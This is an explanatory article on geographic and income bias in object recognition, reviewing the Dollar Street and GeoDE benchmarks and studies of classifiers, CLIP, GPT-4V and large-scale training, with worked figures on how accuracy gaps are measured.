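# Geographic and cultural bias in object recognition: why household objects from poorer and non-Western homes go unrecognised

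## How does a computer learn to name objects, and how can its accuracy be compared between homes?

In object recognition, a computer names the objects in an image. Photo albums use it to sort pictures, search engines use it to find them, and phone apps for blind and low-vision people use it to announce what is on the table. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six systems and found that they were less accurate on everyday items such as soap and spices when the photograph came from a poor home, or from a country outside Europe and North America, than when it came from a rich Western home. Researchers call this systematic difference in accuracy a geographic or income bias, a term that does not imply anyone intended it.

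### Learning from labelled images

The older kind of system, a classifier, has a fixed list of classes (categories of object, such as "soap" or "stove") and gives every image a score for each class. It learns from training data, a large collection of labelled images. An image's label is the class name treated as the right answer.

Take a toy classifier with three classes. Given a photograph of soap, the untrained network might produce scores of 2.0 for "stove", 1.0 for "soap" and 0.1 for "toothbrush". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $s$ into probabilities that add up to one:

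$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here that gives 66% for stove, 24% for soap and 10% for toothbrush. Since the label is "soap", the training program computes a penalty from the probability of that class, usually its negative logarithm. The penalty is about 1.4 in this case and would be zero if the network had put 100% on soap. The program then changes each adjustable number in the network slightly, in the direction that lowers the penalty. No one writes a description of a stove for the network. After many passes over the images, it responds to whatever colours, textures and shapes distinguish the pictures labelled "stove" from the others, and these can include features of the surrounding kitchen.

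The best-known training data of this kind is ImageNet. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The headings come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and the pictures come mostly from the web. From 2010 ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Entrants received labelled training images and unlabelled test images, and a server scored their answers. A fixed set of labelled images used to test and compare systems in this way is called a benchmark.

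The winning error rate in this classification contest fell quickly, from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers won, and to 2.25% in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook that lists these figures, puts a trained human's error rate at about 5%. The organisers retired the contest after 2017 because it had largely served its purpose.

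An error rate is an average over all the test images. If 2 test images in 100 came from poor homes and a system failed on both, its overall accuracy would drop by just two points, and nobody reading only that score would notice. To see the failure, someone has to know which homes the images came from and score the images from poor homes separately.

### Matching images with words

A classifier can only output the classes on its list. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI system that doesn't need a fixed list. CLIP is a vision-language model, meaning that it was trained on images together with text. Its training data was 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet.

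CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. In each training step, the program takes 32,768 matching image-text pairs and compares every image with every text. This makes over a billion combinations, of which only the original pairs match. The program compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. Training raises the similarity of the matching pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones.

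After training, the system uses the same comparison to name objects. The researcher writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a stove", and the system picks the sentence most similar to the image. For example, the similarities might be 0.27 for stove, 0.25 for fireplace and 0.20 for sink. CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor (capped at 100) and converts the results to probabilities with the softmax. With the factor at its cap, stove gets 88% and fireplace 12%, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. This method is called zero-shot classification because the system isn't trained on the test's own classes. CLIP got 76.2% of ImageNet's test images right on its first guess without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

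The wording of the sentence affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by putting the class name into a sentence rather than using it alone, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different sentences. Some class names are also ambiguous, such as "crane", which ImageNet uses for both a machine and a bird. A zero-shot score therefore measures how well a picture matches an English phrase, and a wrong answer may be due to the phrase as much as to the picture.

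Multimodal chatbots are vision-language models too, but they answer in free text. To measure their accuracy, someone has to either decide whether "clay hearth" is correct when the label is "stove", or give the chatbot a list of options to choose from.

### Counting right answers

Accuracy is the share of images that a system names correctly. Most studies of household objects use a lenient version, top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the system's five best guesses. For example, given 200 photographs of stoves, a system's first guess might be "stove" for 120 of them, and its second to fifth guesses might include "stove" for another 50. Its top-1 accuracy, which counts only first guesses, is then 120/200, or 60%, and its top-5 accuracy is 170/200, or 85%.

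According to *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on compressing image networks, most researchers preferred the top-5 measure because ImageNet's classes are so finely divided that even people struggle to tell some of them apart. Allowing five guesses also helps when a photograph of a kitchen shows a stove, a pot and a sink but its label names only one of them. The measure is more lenient when there are fewer classes, however. Five random guesses include the right class 0.5% of the time with 1,000 classes and 12.5% of the time with 40, so top-5 scores from benchmarks with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable.

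The difference between two accuracies is measured in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 66% is six percentage points, but it is also a 10% increase, because six is a tenth of 60. Papers in this field often write "%" for both.

### Dollar Street: photographs with an income attached

Comparing rich and poor homes requires knowing the household income behind each photograph, which pictures from the web almost never include but those in Dollar Street do. Anna Rosling Rönnlund invented Dollar Street at Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that produces teaching material about global development, and did not intend it as a test for computers. According to Gapminder's *Dollar Street* page, she had spent 15 years making public statistics easier to understand and had found that charts did not show what everyday life at different incomes was like. Dollar Street arranges homes from around the world along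 an imaginary street, from poorest to richest, and lets visitors look inside. Rosling Rönnlund and Ola Rosling documented the first homes in 1999, in Sweden and the Dominican Republic.

A photographer spends up to a day in each home, photographing items from a list, such as the family's toothbrushes and favourite shoes. Photographers approach families directly, often with a local helper. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) reports that families received a token gift, such as a portrait, rather than money, so that photographers could not pay for access. This rule is sensible, but it means that the homes are not a random sample of any country, because they belong to willing families whom a photographer happened to find.

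The income figure is an estimate of monthly consumption per adult, including goods that are never sold, such as rice that a family grows and eats. Gapminder's *How the Household's Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated* sets out the steps. An invented family of two adults and a child, for example, might consume goods worth 18,000 units of local currency a month. If 20 units buy locally what one dollar buys in the United States, the family's consumption is worth $900, even if a bank would exchange the 18,000 units for only $300. Gapminder makes this adjustment for purchasing power using World Bank estimates from 2011. Three people who share a home need less than three times as much as one person, so Gapminder counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3. The family counts as 1.8 adults, so its income figure on Dollar Street is $900 / 1.8 = $500 a month.

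Gapminder recommends taking these incomes "with a grain of salt". The families report their own incomes, and the true figure could easily be 25% higher or lower, with larger errors among the poorest. Random errors put some homes in the wrong income group, which should make the measured difference in accuracy between rich and poor homes smaller than the real one. Gapminder also raises some estimates based on possessions visible in the photographs (a family with a car cannot be listed below $240). The incomes therefore depend partly on the pictures, which could slightly exaggerate the difference.

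When images are labelled with household income, researchers can calculate an income gap by subtracting accuracy on images from low-income homes from accuracy on images from high-income homes. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues sorted their images into four income groups and tested seven ready-made classifiers. Average top-5 accuracy was 57.4% in the richest group and 18.0% in the poorest, an income gap of 39.4 percentage points, or a relative drop of 69%.

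The size of the gap depends partly on how researchers group homes by income. The poorest group in that test reached up to about $200 a month and the richest began at about $2,000. DeVries and colleagues compared homes below $50 with homes above $3,500, while *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) used low, medium and high income groups. If accuracy climbs steadily with income, narrower groups at the two extremes produce a larger gap for the same system. Studies also score answers differently. DeVries and colleagues had people judge whether any of five answers fitted the label, whereas Gaviria Rojas and colleagues used a much stricter test, requiring a match with a particular ImageNet class. A gap can also shrink because a system got worse on rich homes, so it helps to look at both accuracies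 as well as the difference.

### Two versions under one name

Studies that cite "Dollar Street" do not all use the same photographs. The 2019 test by DeVries and colleagues used photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries, sorted into 135 classes. They dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item", which left 117 classes and 20,455 images. The 2022 release, which Gaviria Rojas and colleagues prepared with the non-profit MLCommons, has 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, sorted into 289 "topics". They also removed images with incomplete records or with consent forms that fell short of newer privacy law, so the newer set does not simply extend the older one.

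Some papers mix up the two versions. Gustafson and colleagues, for instance, describe 38,000 images from 54 countries, which pairs the newer image count with the older country count. Most studies test on only part of the collection. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues kept the 21,536 images whose topics matched one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Gustafson and colleagues annotated about 14,000.

The 2022 release covers regions unevenly. Asia supplies 17,080 images, the Americas 7,702, Africa 7,516 and Europe 6,181 (sums of the country counts; the paper's regional table swaps Asia and the Americas). India alone has 4,704 images, while Canada has 45. The average home contributed about 95, so the Canadian images may well come from a single household, and an accuracy figure for Canada would mean very little. Incomes are covered much better, ranging from $26.99 to $19,671 a month, with a median of $685.

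### GeoDE: the same photograph, commissioned in six regions

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) commissioned 61,940 new photographs, at $1.08 each, from more than 4,500 paid contributors in 2022 through the data company Appen. The photographs cover 40 classes, from hand soap and stoves to buses and religious buildings, and come from six regions: Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia.

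All contributors were told to photograph a single object in good light, with nothing in front of it and no blur, and to make it fill at least a quarter of the frame. Appen's staff checked every submission. Nearly every class has at least 150 images from each region, but the regions are only roughly balanced. For example, there are 553 images of stoves from Africa and 191 from East Asia.

GeoDE can be used to measure a regional gap, the difference in accuracy between countries or world regions. CLIP correctly named 85.8% of GeoDE's European images and 78.7% of its African ones, a gap of 7.1 percentage points. This gap is hard to attribute to bad photographs or a different mix of objects, because every region has the same classes and instructions and roughly the same number of images. In Dollar Street, a different mix of objects could explain a gap, because the things photographed vary a lot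 from home to home.

| | Dollar Street, 2019 test | Dollar Street, 2022 release | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 20,455 | 38,479 | 61,940 |
| Classes | 117 (of 135) | 289 | 40 |
| Source | 264 homes | 404 homes | over 4,500 paid contributors |
| Places | 54 countries | 63 countries | 6 regions |
| Household income | yes | yes | no |
| Same photo instructions and similar numbers per class and region | no | no | yes |

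It is harder to say how well the 7.1-point gap reflects ordinary life. Ramaswamy and colleagues deliberately picked classes that were likely to look different around the world, so the gap for a typical object may be smaller. But a clear, well-lit picture of one object is easier to recognise than many phone photos taken in a dim kitchen. The wording of requests also affected which photos contributors sent. They sent too few photos of stoves until the request specified "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which does not mention wood or charcoal. GeoDE's "Americas" images come mainly from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, whereas Dollar Street's America includes 1,794 images from the United States.

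GeoDE's largest omission is household income. It records the location of each photograph and the type of phone, but not what the household earns. Every contributor had a smartphone, and Ramaswamy and colleagues state in the datasheet that the collection "does not exhibit economic diversity". A home living on $27 a month, like the poorest on Dollar Street, is very unlikely to be in it. GeoDE's regional accuracy gap is therefore a gap among people well enough off to own a smartphone, and it could be modest even if the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes within each region were large. Dollar Street covers the whole range of incomes, but its poor homes are more common in some regions than in others, so a raw comparison between Africa and Europe is partly a comparison between poor and rich.

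## How was the difference found, and how large was it?

In February 2019 DeVries and colleagues at Facebook's AI research lab ran Dollar Street photographs through five commercial online image-recognition services: Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and IBM Watson. They also tested a ResNet-101, a 101-layer neural network trained only on public images. It was strong for its time, with 78.8% of its first guesses on ImageNet correct. A 2017 analysis by Shankar and colleagues had already suggested that, for some classes, a classifier's confidence depended on where the picture came from. Facebook AI (2019) presented the Dollar Street test as the first systematic measurement of accuracy for communities across the world.

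### Six systems, sorted by income

Each service has its own vocabulary, which may not include Dollar Street's 117 class names, so a computer can't score the answers by simple matching. The researchers therefore used human judges, all living in the United States, who saw each photograph beside the system's guesses. The judges' leniency is probably one reason the 2019 gap is so much smaller than the 39.4 points that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found with a stricter test.

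DeVries and colleagues then sorted the images by household income into groups of about 2,372. The chart of results marks ten income levels, and ten groups of that size would need 23,720 images, but the paper lists 20,455. This discrepancy matters little for the result. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10% lower for images from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes above $3,500, and every system showed the same pattern.

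One sentence in the paper's introduction mistakenly describes the "error rate" as about 10% lower in the poorest homes, which would mean that the systems worked better there. The results section and the chart clearly show that accuracy was lower, not the error rate. It is also unclear whether "10%" means percentage points or a relative drop, though the difference is small. If accuracy in the richest homes were 90%, a relative drop of 10% would be nine percentage points instead of ten.

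The images in each income group aren't independent, because a photographer took dozens of them in each home. If they were, the margin of error on the difference would be only about two points, given 2,372 images per group and an accuracy of around 80%. The 264 homes work out at about 26 per group, so a few unusual homes could shift a group's accuracy by more than that. The steady rise in accuracy across the income groups is more convincing evidence of a real difference than the exact size of the gap between the poorest and richest groups.

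Accuracy also varied by country. On a map of the average results, the colours run from about 60% to about 90%. The full paper reports that the systems were about 15 points more accurate in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso, but its introduction gives a gap of 15 to 20 points. In the workshop version, DeVries and colleagues attribute the 15-point difference to Amazon Rekognition alone. The figure is best treated as approximate, and it may apply to only one product.

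To separate the effect of income from that of country, the researchers repeated the test on India alone, which had the most photographs (2,221). Accuracy still rose with income. Each income group had only about 200 images, but the result is good evidence that the income gap isn't just a difference between countries.

The income gap varies widely between classes. The workshop version charts the 20 classes with the widest gaps, on a scale that runs from 22 to 38 points. They include living rooms, beds, bathrooms, kitchens, sofas, stoves, refrigerators, wall clocks and shampoo. If every class counted equally, these 20 classes (about a sixth of the total) would account for more than a third of the overall gap. For many of the remaining classes, the gap must have been well below 10%.

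Facebook's own recognition system did no better than the others. According to Facebook AI, the system's accuracy varied by roughly 20% between income groups, and the systems as a whole did 10% to 20% better on objects from the wealthiest homes than on those from the poorest. VentureBeat's *Major object recognition systems favor people with more money* reports that a spokesperson declined to give figures for each of the other companies, so customers in 2019 could not tell from these results which service had the largest gap.

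### Two photographs of soap

The paper's best-known example sets soap from a home in Nepal beside soap from a home in the UK. These are the guesses that the six systems gave:

| System | Soap, Nepal ($288 a month) | Soap, UK ($1,890 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | food, cheese, bread, cake, sandwich | toilet, design, art, sink |
| Clarifai | food, wood, cooking, delicious, healthy | people, faucet, healthcare, lavatory, wash closet |
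| Google | food, dish, cuisine, comfort food, spam | product, liquid, water, fluid, bathroom accessory |
| Amazon | food, confectionary, sweets, burger | sink, indoors, bottle, sink faucet |
| Watson | food, food product, turmeric, seasoning | gas tank, storage tank, toiletry, dispenser, soap dispenser |
| ResNet-101 | food, dish, matter, fast food, nutriment | lotion, toiletry, soap dispenser, dispenser, after shave |

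All six systems put "food" first for the Nepalese soap, and none of their 28 guesses has anything to do with washing. For the British soap, most of the guesses are at least things found in a bathroom, but only those from Watson and ResNet-101 include the word "soap", and only as part of "soap dispenser". Azure and Amazon name the sink. A strict scorer would fail at least four of the six systems on the British picture too, so the contrast is partly in how far off the wrong answers are.

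The Nepalese home, at $288 a month, was near the fourth of the ten income levels on the chart, so it was not among the very poorest either.

A second pair shows spices in the Philippines ($262 a month) and the United States ($4,559). Google's guesses included "drink" and "plastic bottle" for the Filipino spices, and "seasoning" and "spice rack" for the American ones. But Watson recognised the Filipino spices as a "condiment" and "food seasoning", and Azure got both pictures wrong, labelling one as beer and the other as a wall. The researchers chose these four photographs as illustrations, and the evidence for a gap comes from the other 20,000 or so.

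DeVries and colleagues suggested two explanations: the objects look different from home to home, and they appear in different surroundings. A toothbrush, for example, may be in a home that has no bathroom. Gustafson and colleagues later tested ideas of this kind by labelling photographs for colour, shape and background.

### CLIP and the toilet paper

Four years after the Facebook test, *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) examined whether CLIP had the same weakness. CLIP was trained on captioned images from across the internet, which might have covered a wider range of homes than the older classifiers' training data. The researchers used the 2022 release of Dollar Street, excluded 19 subjective topics such as "things I wish I had", and split the remaining images into four income groups of about equal size.

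The first measure was the raw similarity between an image and its own label, written as a sentence ("This is a photo of a toilet"). The second was a search test. For each topic, a program ranked every image in the collection by its similarity to the topic's name and kept the top N, where N was the number of images that had that label. Recall is the share of the images with that label that the program kept. Suppose 100 photographs are labelled "toilet paper", 25 from each income group, so the program keeps the 100 highest-ranked images. If those include 20 of the 25 from rich homes, recall for rich homes is 80%.

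| Monthly income | Average similarity to own label | Recall for "toilet paper" |
|---|---|---|
| $27–195 | 0.233 | 7.3% |
| $195–685 | 0.250 | 36.7% |
| $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 69.9% |
| $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 86.5% |

The differences in similarity are small, but they matter in CLIP. With its scaling factor at the cap of 100, lowering the right label's score by 0.023 (the difference between the bottom and top rows) cuts its odds against any rival label by a factor of ten, provided that the rival's score stays the same. Average similarity is still an indirect sign of accuracy, because a picture that matches its own label poorly might match every other label poorly too, and CLIP would then still get it right.

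The absolute level of the scores means even less. Even the richest group's average falls below 0.30, the threshold for a relevant caption in LAION, a large public collection of image-text pairs. The pattern across incomes is more informative. Similarity rises with income up to about $700 a month and is then flat, so on this measure CLIP did no better on rich homes than on upper-middle ones. Across all the images, the rank correlation between income and similarity was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Two larger versions of CLIP also scored lowest on the poorest group.

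The search test gave a much starker result, with CLIP missing 86.5% of the images from the poorest group across all topics. "Toilet" and "wardrobe" showed the same pattern as toilet paper, with recall above 80% in the richest group and below 15% in the poorest. Someone using CLIP to search a photo collection for toilets would find most of those in rich homes and hardly any of those in poor ones.

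These figures can't be compared with the 10% from 2019, because a search returns only a limited number of images. A photograph from a poor home can be left out even if CLIP would have named it correctly, because clearer examples or lookalikes with another label rank above it. Some of the missed images were also very hard to recognise. Under "toilet paper", Dollar Street includes pictures of grass, leaves, newspaper and water, and Nwatu and colleagues would expect CLIP to do poorly on these.

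A different mix of objects in rich and poor homes can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears within single topics. Of the 199 topics with images from all four income groups, 137 (69%) showed a similar pattern of worse recall in poorer homes. In some of the other 62, recall was best for the poorest group. At every income level, hairbrushes were relatively easy to find and drainage was difficult.

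CLIP occasionally did well on photographs from poor homes for a dubious reason. It tends to react to single words rather than to the meaning of a phrase, so a photograph labelled "get water" scored highly if a lake or puddle was visible, even when nobody was getting water.

Differences between countries largely followed income. Seven of the ten countries with the worst recall were African countries with low average incomes, while the ten best were mostly rich, with Guatemala as an exception. The best countries' recall was up to 40% higher than the worst countries'. Dollar Street provides limited evidence about rich African homes or poor European ones, because about half of its African households fall in the two lower income groups and most of its European households fall in the two upper ones. Some countries are also represented by only one or two homes (Canada by one).

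Nwatu and colleagues also tried to measure how varied the objects are. They averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of all images for each topic, country and income level, then looked up the ten most similar averages. The average for beds in poor Malawian homes was close to the one for walls in rich French homes, and toilets in poor Nigerian homes were close to backyards in rich Chinese homes. For topics in poor homes, 47% of the closest matches had unrelated names, against 33% for topics in rich homes. The researchers conclude that objects in poor homes vary more in appearance. That may well be true, but the measurement relies on CLIP's descriptions, and a system that describes poor homes badly would also produce unrelated matches, even if the objects were no more varied.

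### Bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms

Rooms were among the classes with the widest gaps in 2019, and Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024), in *Digital divides in scene recognition*, examined them more closely. They took 1,193 Dollar Street photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, from homes with incomes between $27 and $14,753 a month, and made sure that no people were visible. They limited the number of images per country so that heavily photographed countries would not dominate. Six neural networks then classified the pictures. All six had learned to tell apart the 365 kinds of scene in Places, a collection of images from web searches. For three of them, the paper compares accuracy on Dollar Street with accuracy on Places' own test images:

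| Network | First guess right: Places | First guess right: Dollar Street | Top five: Places | Top five: Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53% | 21% | 83% | 47% |
| ResNet-18 | 55% | 32% | 85% | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | 55% | 33% | 85% | 62% |

Drops of 22 to 36 points are large, but income can't fully explain them. The Places test covers all 365 kinds of scene, while the Dollar Street test covers only four, which may be harder or easier to recognise than average. Photographs that people chose to put on the web may also be clearer than those a photographer took to record every room in a house.

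The comparison within Dollar Street is fairer because it covers the same four rooms throughout. Greene and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used a family's income and its country's Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy, to predict whether a network was right. Accuracy rose with family income and, among families with the same income, with the country's level of development. Together the two measures accounted for 43% of the variation in whether the first guess was right, a large share for a model with no information about what the pictures showed.

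Greene and colleagues identified nine Places classes that would be insulting labels for a home: burial chamber, catacomb, cemetery, jail cell, junkyard, landfill, mausoleum, ruin and slum. The networks included at least one of these in their five best guesses for 27% of the images. Five classes picked at random from the 365 would include one about 12% of the time, so the networks did worse than chance on pictures of ordinary rooms. However, a fifth guess may have a very low probability, and an app that displays only the first guess would not show it. The insulting labels became less common as family income rose. At the same income, the odds of receiving one were about 4.5 times as high in the least developed group of countries as in the most developed.

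Greene and colleagues found a related tendency in CLIP when they compared each photograph with 20 pleasant words, such as "joy" and "vacation", and 20 unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "murder". Pictures from poorer homes matched the unpleasant words better. This result probably overstates CLIP's prejudice, because the unpleasant words included "poverty", and matching that word to a picture of a poor home is partly accurate description.

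Greene and colleagues also tested for the bias within a rich country, using 795,856 Airbnb photographs from counties across the United States and leaving out the more expensive half of the listings. Most of the photographs had no labels to check answers against, so the researchers measured the networks' uncertainty as entropy. Entropy is 0 bits when a network puts all its probability on one class, 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between two, and about 8.5 bits when it is spread evenly over all 365. On Dollar Street, higher entropy had gone with more mistakes. In the American photographs, entropy was higher in counties with lower incomes, less education and less health insurance. This is much weaker evidence than the Dollar Street result. The effect of income was tiny, with a coefficient of 0.007 bits against a baseline of 3.16, and with so many photographs even a trivial difference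 passes a significance test. A county's average income is also a poor guide to an individual host's income.

Finally, Greene and colleagues gave the Dollar Street rooms to GPT-4V, an OpenAI chatbot model that accepts images, and asked for a single category label. It was far more accurate than the older networks, but the gap remained:

| Human Development Index of the country | Correct | Vague (such as "room" or "dwelling") | Potentially offensive |
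|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% | 3% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% | 2% |
| High | 79% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% | 0% |

Once the analysis accounted for family income, a country's development level no longer made a significant difference to GPT-4V's accuracy. Family income mattered in its own right, as it had in the Indian photographs of 2019.

Much of GPT-4V's gap came from vague answers rather than false ones. If the 48-point gap counts every vague answer as wrong, then GPT-4V misnamed about 20% of rooms in the least developed countries and 4% in the most developed, a gap of 16 points. Greene and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V may use a general word when it is unsure, or that OpenAI may have trained it to avoid labels that could offend. "Room" is a safer answer than "jail cell", but it is of little use to someone who wants to know which room it is.

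## Have newer and larger models closed the gap?

Newer and larger models have mostly not closed the gap on Dollar Street. Newer models get more photographs right at every income level, but in a 2025 experiment with up to 100 billion training images, the largest model's income gap stayed at about 32 percentage points. On GeoDE, where every contributor owned a smartphone, the gap between Europe and Africa is much smaller, and the same model brought it below three points. The developers of the models discussed here made general improvements, through better designs, more computing or more data, and did not choose training images to cover poor homes.

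### Progress on ImageNet and progress in homes

For a decade, a better recognition system meant one with higher accuracy on ImageNet. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) examined whether gains on ImageNet carried over to household objects around the world. They tested 98 models, from small classifiers to versions of CLIP trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, and scored only each model's top prediction.

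The researchers plotted each model's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy on another benchmark and fitted a straight line. The slope is the number of points models typically gain on the other benchmark for each extra point on ImageNet. It averaged 1.44 for three standard robustness tests, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions, and was 0.53 for Dollar Street. Over the whole range of models, accuracy rose by about 63 points on the standard tests, 34 on GeoDE and 19 on Dollar Street.

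Richards and colleagues measured each model's gap as its accuracy on European images minus its accuracy on African ones. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, so the gap widened, more than tripling between the weakest models and the best. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates for both regions, and a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict its gap.

The tripling is less serious than it sounds, since very weak models have small gaps partly because they fail almost everywhere. If the best models' gap was about 17 points, the weakest models' gap was under 6. A model that got 6% of African photographs and 11% of European ones right would have a gap of only five points. Comparing reasonably good models is more informative. ResNets, the family of classifiers that includes the one in the 2019 test, had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and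 5.0 on GeoDE, while the best CLIP model's gaps were 17.0 and 6.5.

Even those figures are not directly comparable, because the ResNets had to answer with ImageNet's class names, which the researchers matched to Dollar Street's, while CLIP chose among Dollar Street's own names. The safest reading is that CLIP did not narrow the gap, despite being trained on far more data.

GeoDE is roughly balanced between regions, but Dollar Street is not, although Richards and colleagues describe both benchmarks that way. Dollar Street's regional gap is partly an income gap, which may be why better models widen the regional gap on one benchmark but not the other.

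Training techniques meant to make a classifier less sensitive to superficial changes in an image didn't reliably help either. Richards and colleagues tried five, and four of them narrowed the gap on one benchmark but widened it on the other. The fifth, AugMix, which trains a network on blends of distorted copies of each picture, cut the gap from 15.2 to 14.2 points on Dollar Street and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another, gave the highest ImageNet accuracy of the five but widened the Dollar Street gap to 16.1.

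Two other studies from 2023 found similar results. Gustafson and colleagues measured a 25.7% drop in CLIP's top-5 accuracy from high-income to low-income homes. Most of the other models they tested, some trained on up to a billion images, had comparable drops. *DataComp* (2023), a study of how to select training data for CLIP-like models, reports that its more accurate models had a larger gap between income groups on Dollar Street.

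### A hundred times more data

Comparing existing models can't isolate the effect of scale, because the models differ in many other ways. Richards and colleagues found that the average gap grew slightly with more training data and with larger networks, but their error bars were too wide to establish a trend. Two years later, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They trained the same networks on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. The largest set is 250 times the size of CLIP's.

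The networks were SigLIP models, which are similar to CLIP, in three sizes. The two smaller datasets were random samples of the largest. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model with only 1 billion pairs went through them 100 times. Networks of the same size therefore used the same amount of computing, and any difference between them comes from the variety of the data. Wang and colleagues also left out the usual quality and language filters, which might have removed images of unfamiliar homes.

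They then tested zero-shot classification on about 21,000 Dollar Street images in 96 classes. These are the results for the largest network, which has about 600 million adjustable numbers:

| Monthly household income | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $200 | 32.3% | 33.9% | 34.1% |
| $200–685 | 44.9% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| $685–1,998 | 58.4% | 58.6% | 62.2% |
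| Above $1,998 | 64.5% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| Income gap (points) | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

A hundredfold increase in data raised accuracy in the poorest homes by less than two points and left the gap between them and the richest homes unchanged. The two middle income groups gained the most, between three and four points each, but the gap doesn't reflect their improvement.

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on 100 billion examples reduces disparity. On Dollar Street, the gap clearly narrowed only for the smallest network, from 32.5 to 29.0 points, and about one point of that fall came from lower accuracy in the richest homes. The middle-sized network's gap rose slightly, from 29.7 to 30.4.

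Enlarging the network didn't close the gap either. With 100 billion pairs, moving from the smallest network to the largest added 5.1 points in the richest homes and 2.1 in the poorest, so the gap widened by about three points. This fits what Richards and colleagues had seen across their collection of models.

The evidence of improvement is stronger on GeoDE. As the data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, the largest network's gap between Europe and Africa fell from 3.6 to 2.7 points. All three networks had a smaller gap with 100 billion pairs than with 10 billion. But the changes are small and not always in the same direction. The smallest network's gap rose from 4.7 to 5.5 points, then fell to 4.4, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

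The study's most prominent result measures how well models guess which country a photograph came from, not how well they name objects. Wang and colleagues report that one network's accuracy on this Dollar Street task rose from 35.9% to 41.7% when it was trained on 100 billion image-text pairs instead of 10 billion. For the largest network, going from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs raised accuracy at guessing the country by about 11 points and accuracy at naming the object by less than 3. A model can apparently learn what homes in a country look like without getting much better at recognising the objects in them.

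Wang and colleagues also fitted curves to each model's errors during training and extrapolated them to unlimited computing power. For the largest network, the projected error rate levels off at about 44% on Dollar Street, whichever of the three datasets it is trained on, and at about 3.5% on GeoDE. These projections are uncertain, and part of the 44% may come from faulty or ill-matched labels, which a better model would not fix. Still, they give little reason to expect that training on more of the same web data would make errors on Dollar Street rare.

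### When two measures disagree

The shrinking gap on GeoDE is measured in percentage points, but two groups can also be compared by the ratio of their error rates. That ratio can rise even as the gap in percentage points falls.

Suppose a system names 90% of objects correctly in rich homes and 70% in poor ones, and a new version raises these figures to 96% and 88%. The accuracy gap falls from 20 percentage points to 8, but the error rate in poor homes is still three times the rate in rich homes. It was 30% compared with 10%, and is now 12% compared with 4%.

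The link between the measures is simple. If $e_r$ is the error rate in rich homes and $R$ is the ratio of the poor homes' error rate to it, then

$$\text{gap} = (R - 1)\, e_r$$

If error rates fall everywhere and $R$ stays the same, the gap must shrink. In the example, $R$ is 3 throughout, so the gap is always twice the rich homes' error rate, and it falls from 20 (2 × 10) to 8 (2 × 4).

Wang and colleagues publish error rates by group, which makes it possible to calculate both measures for their models:

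| Test and model | Lower group's accuracy | Higher group's accuracy | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, old version | 70% | 90% | 20 | 3.0 |
| Invented example, new version | 88% | 96% | 8 | 3.0 |
| GeoDE, smallest network, 100 billion pairs | 88.8% | 93.3% | 4.4 | 1.65 |
| GeoDE, largest network, 100 billion pairs | 93.6% | 96.3% | 2.7 | 1.71 |
| Dollar Street, largest network, 1 billion pairs | 32.3% | 64.5% | 32.2 | 1.91 |
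| Dollar Street, largest network, 100 billion pairs | 34.1% | 66.1% | 32.1 | 1.95 |

(On GeoDE the lower group is Africa and the higher is Europe. On Dollar Street they are homes below $200 and above $1,998 a month.)

On GeoDE, the larger network cut the gap by about 40%, but it still made about 1.7 times as many errors on African images as on European ones, because errors fell by roughly the same proportion in both regions. On Dollar Street, neither the gap nor the error ratio improved.

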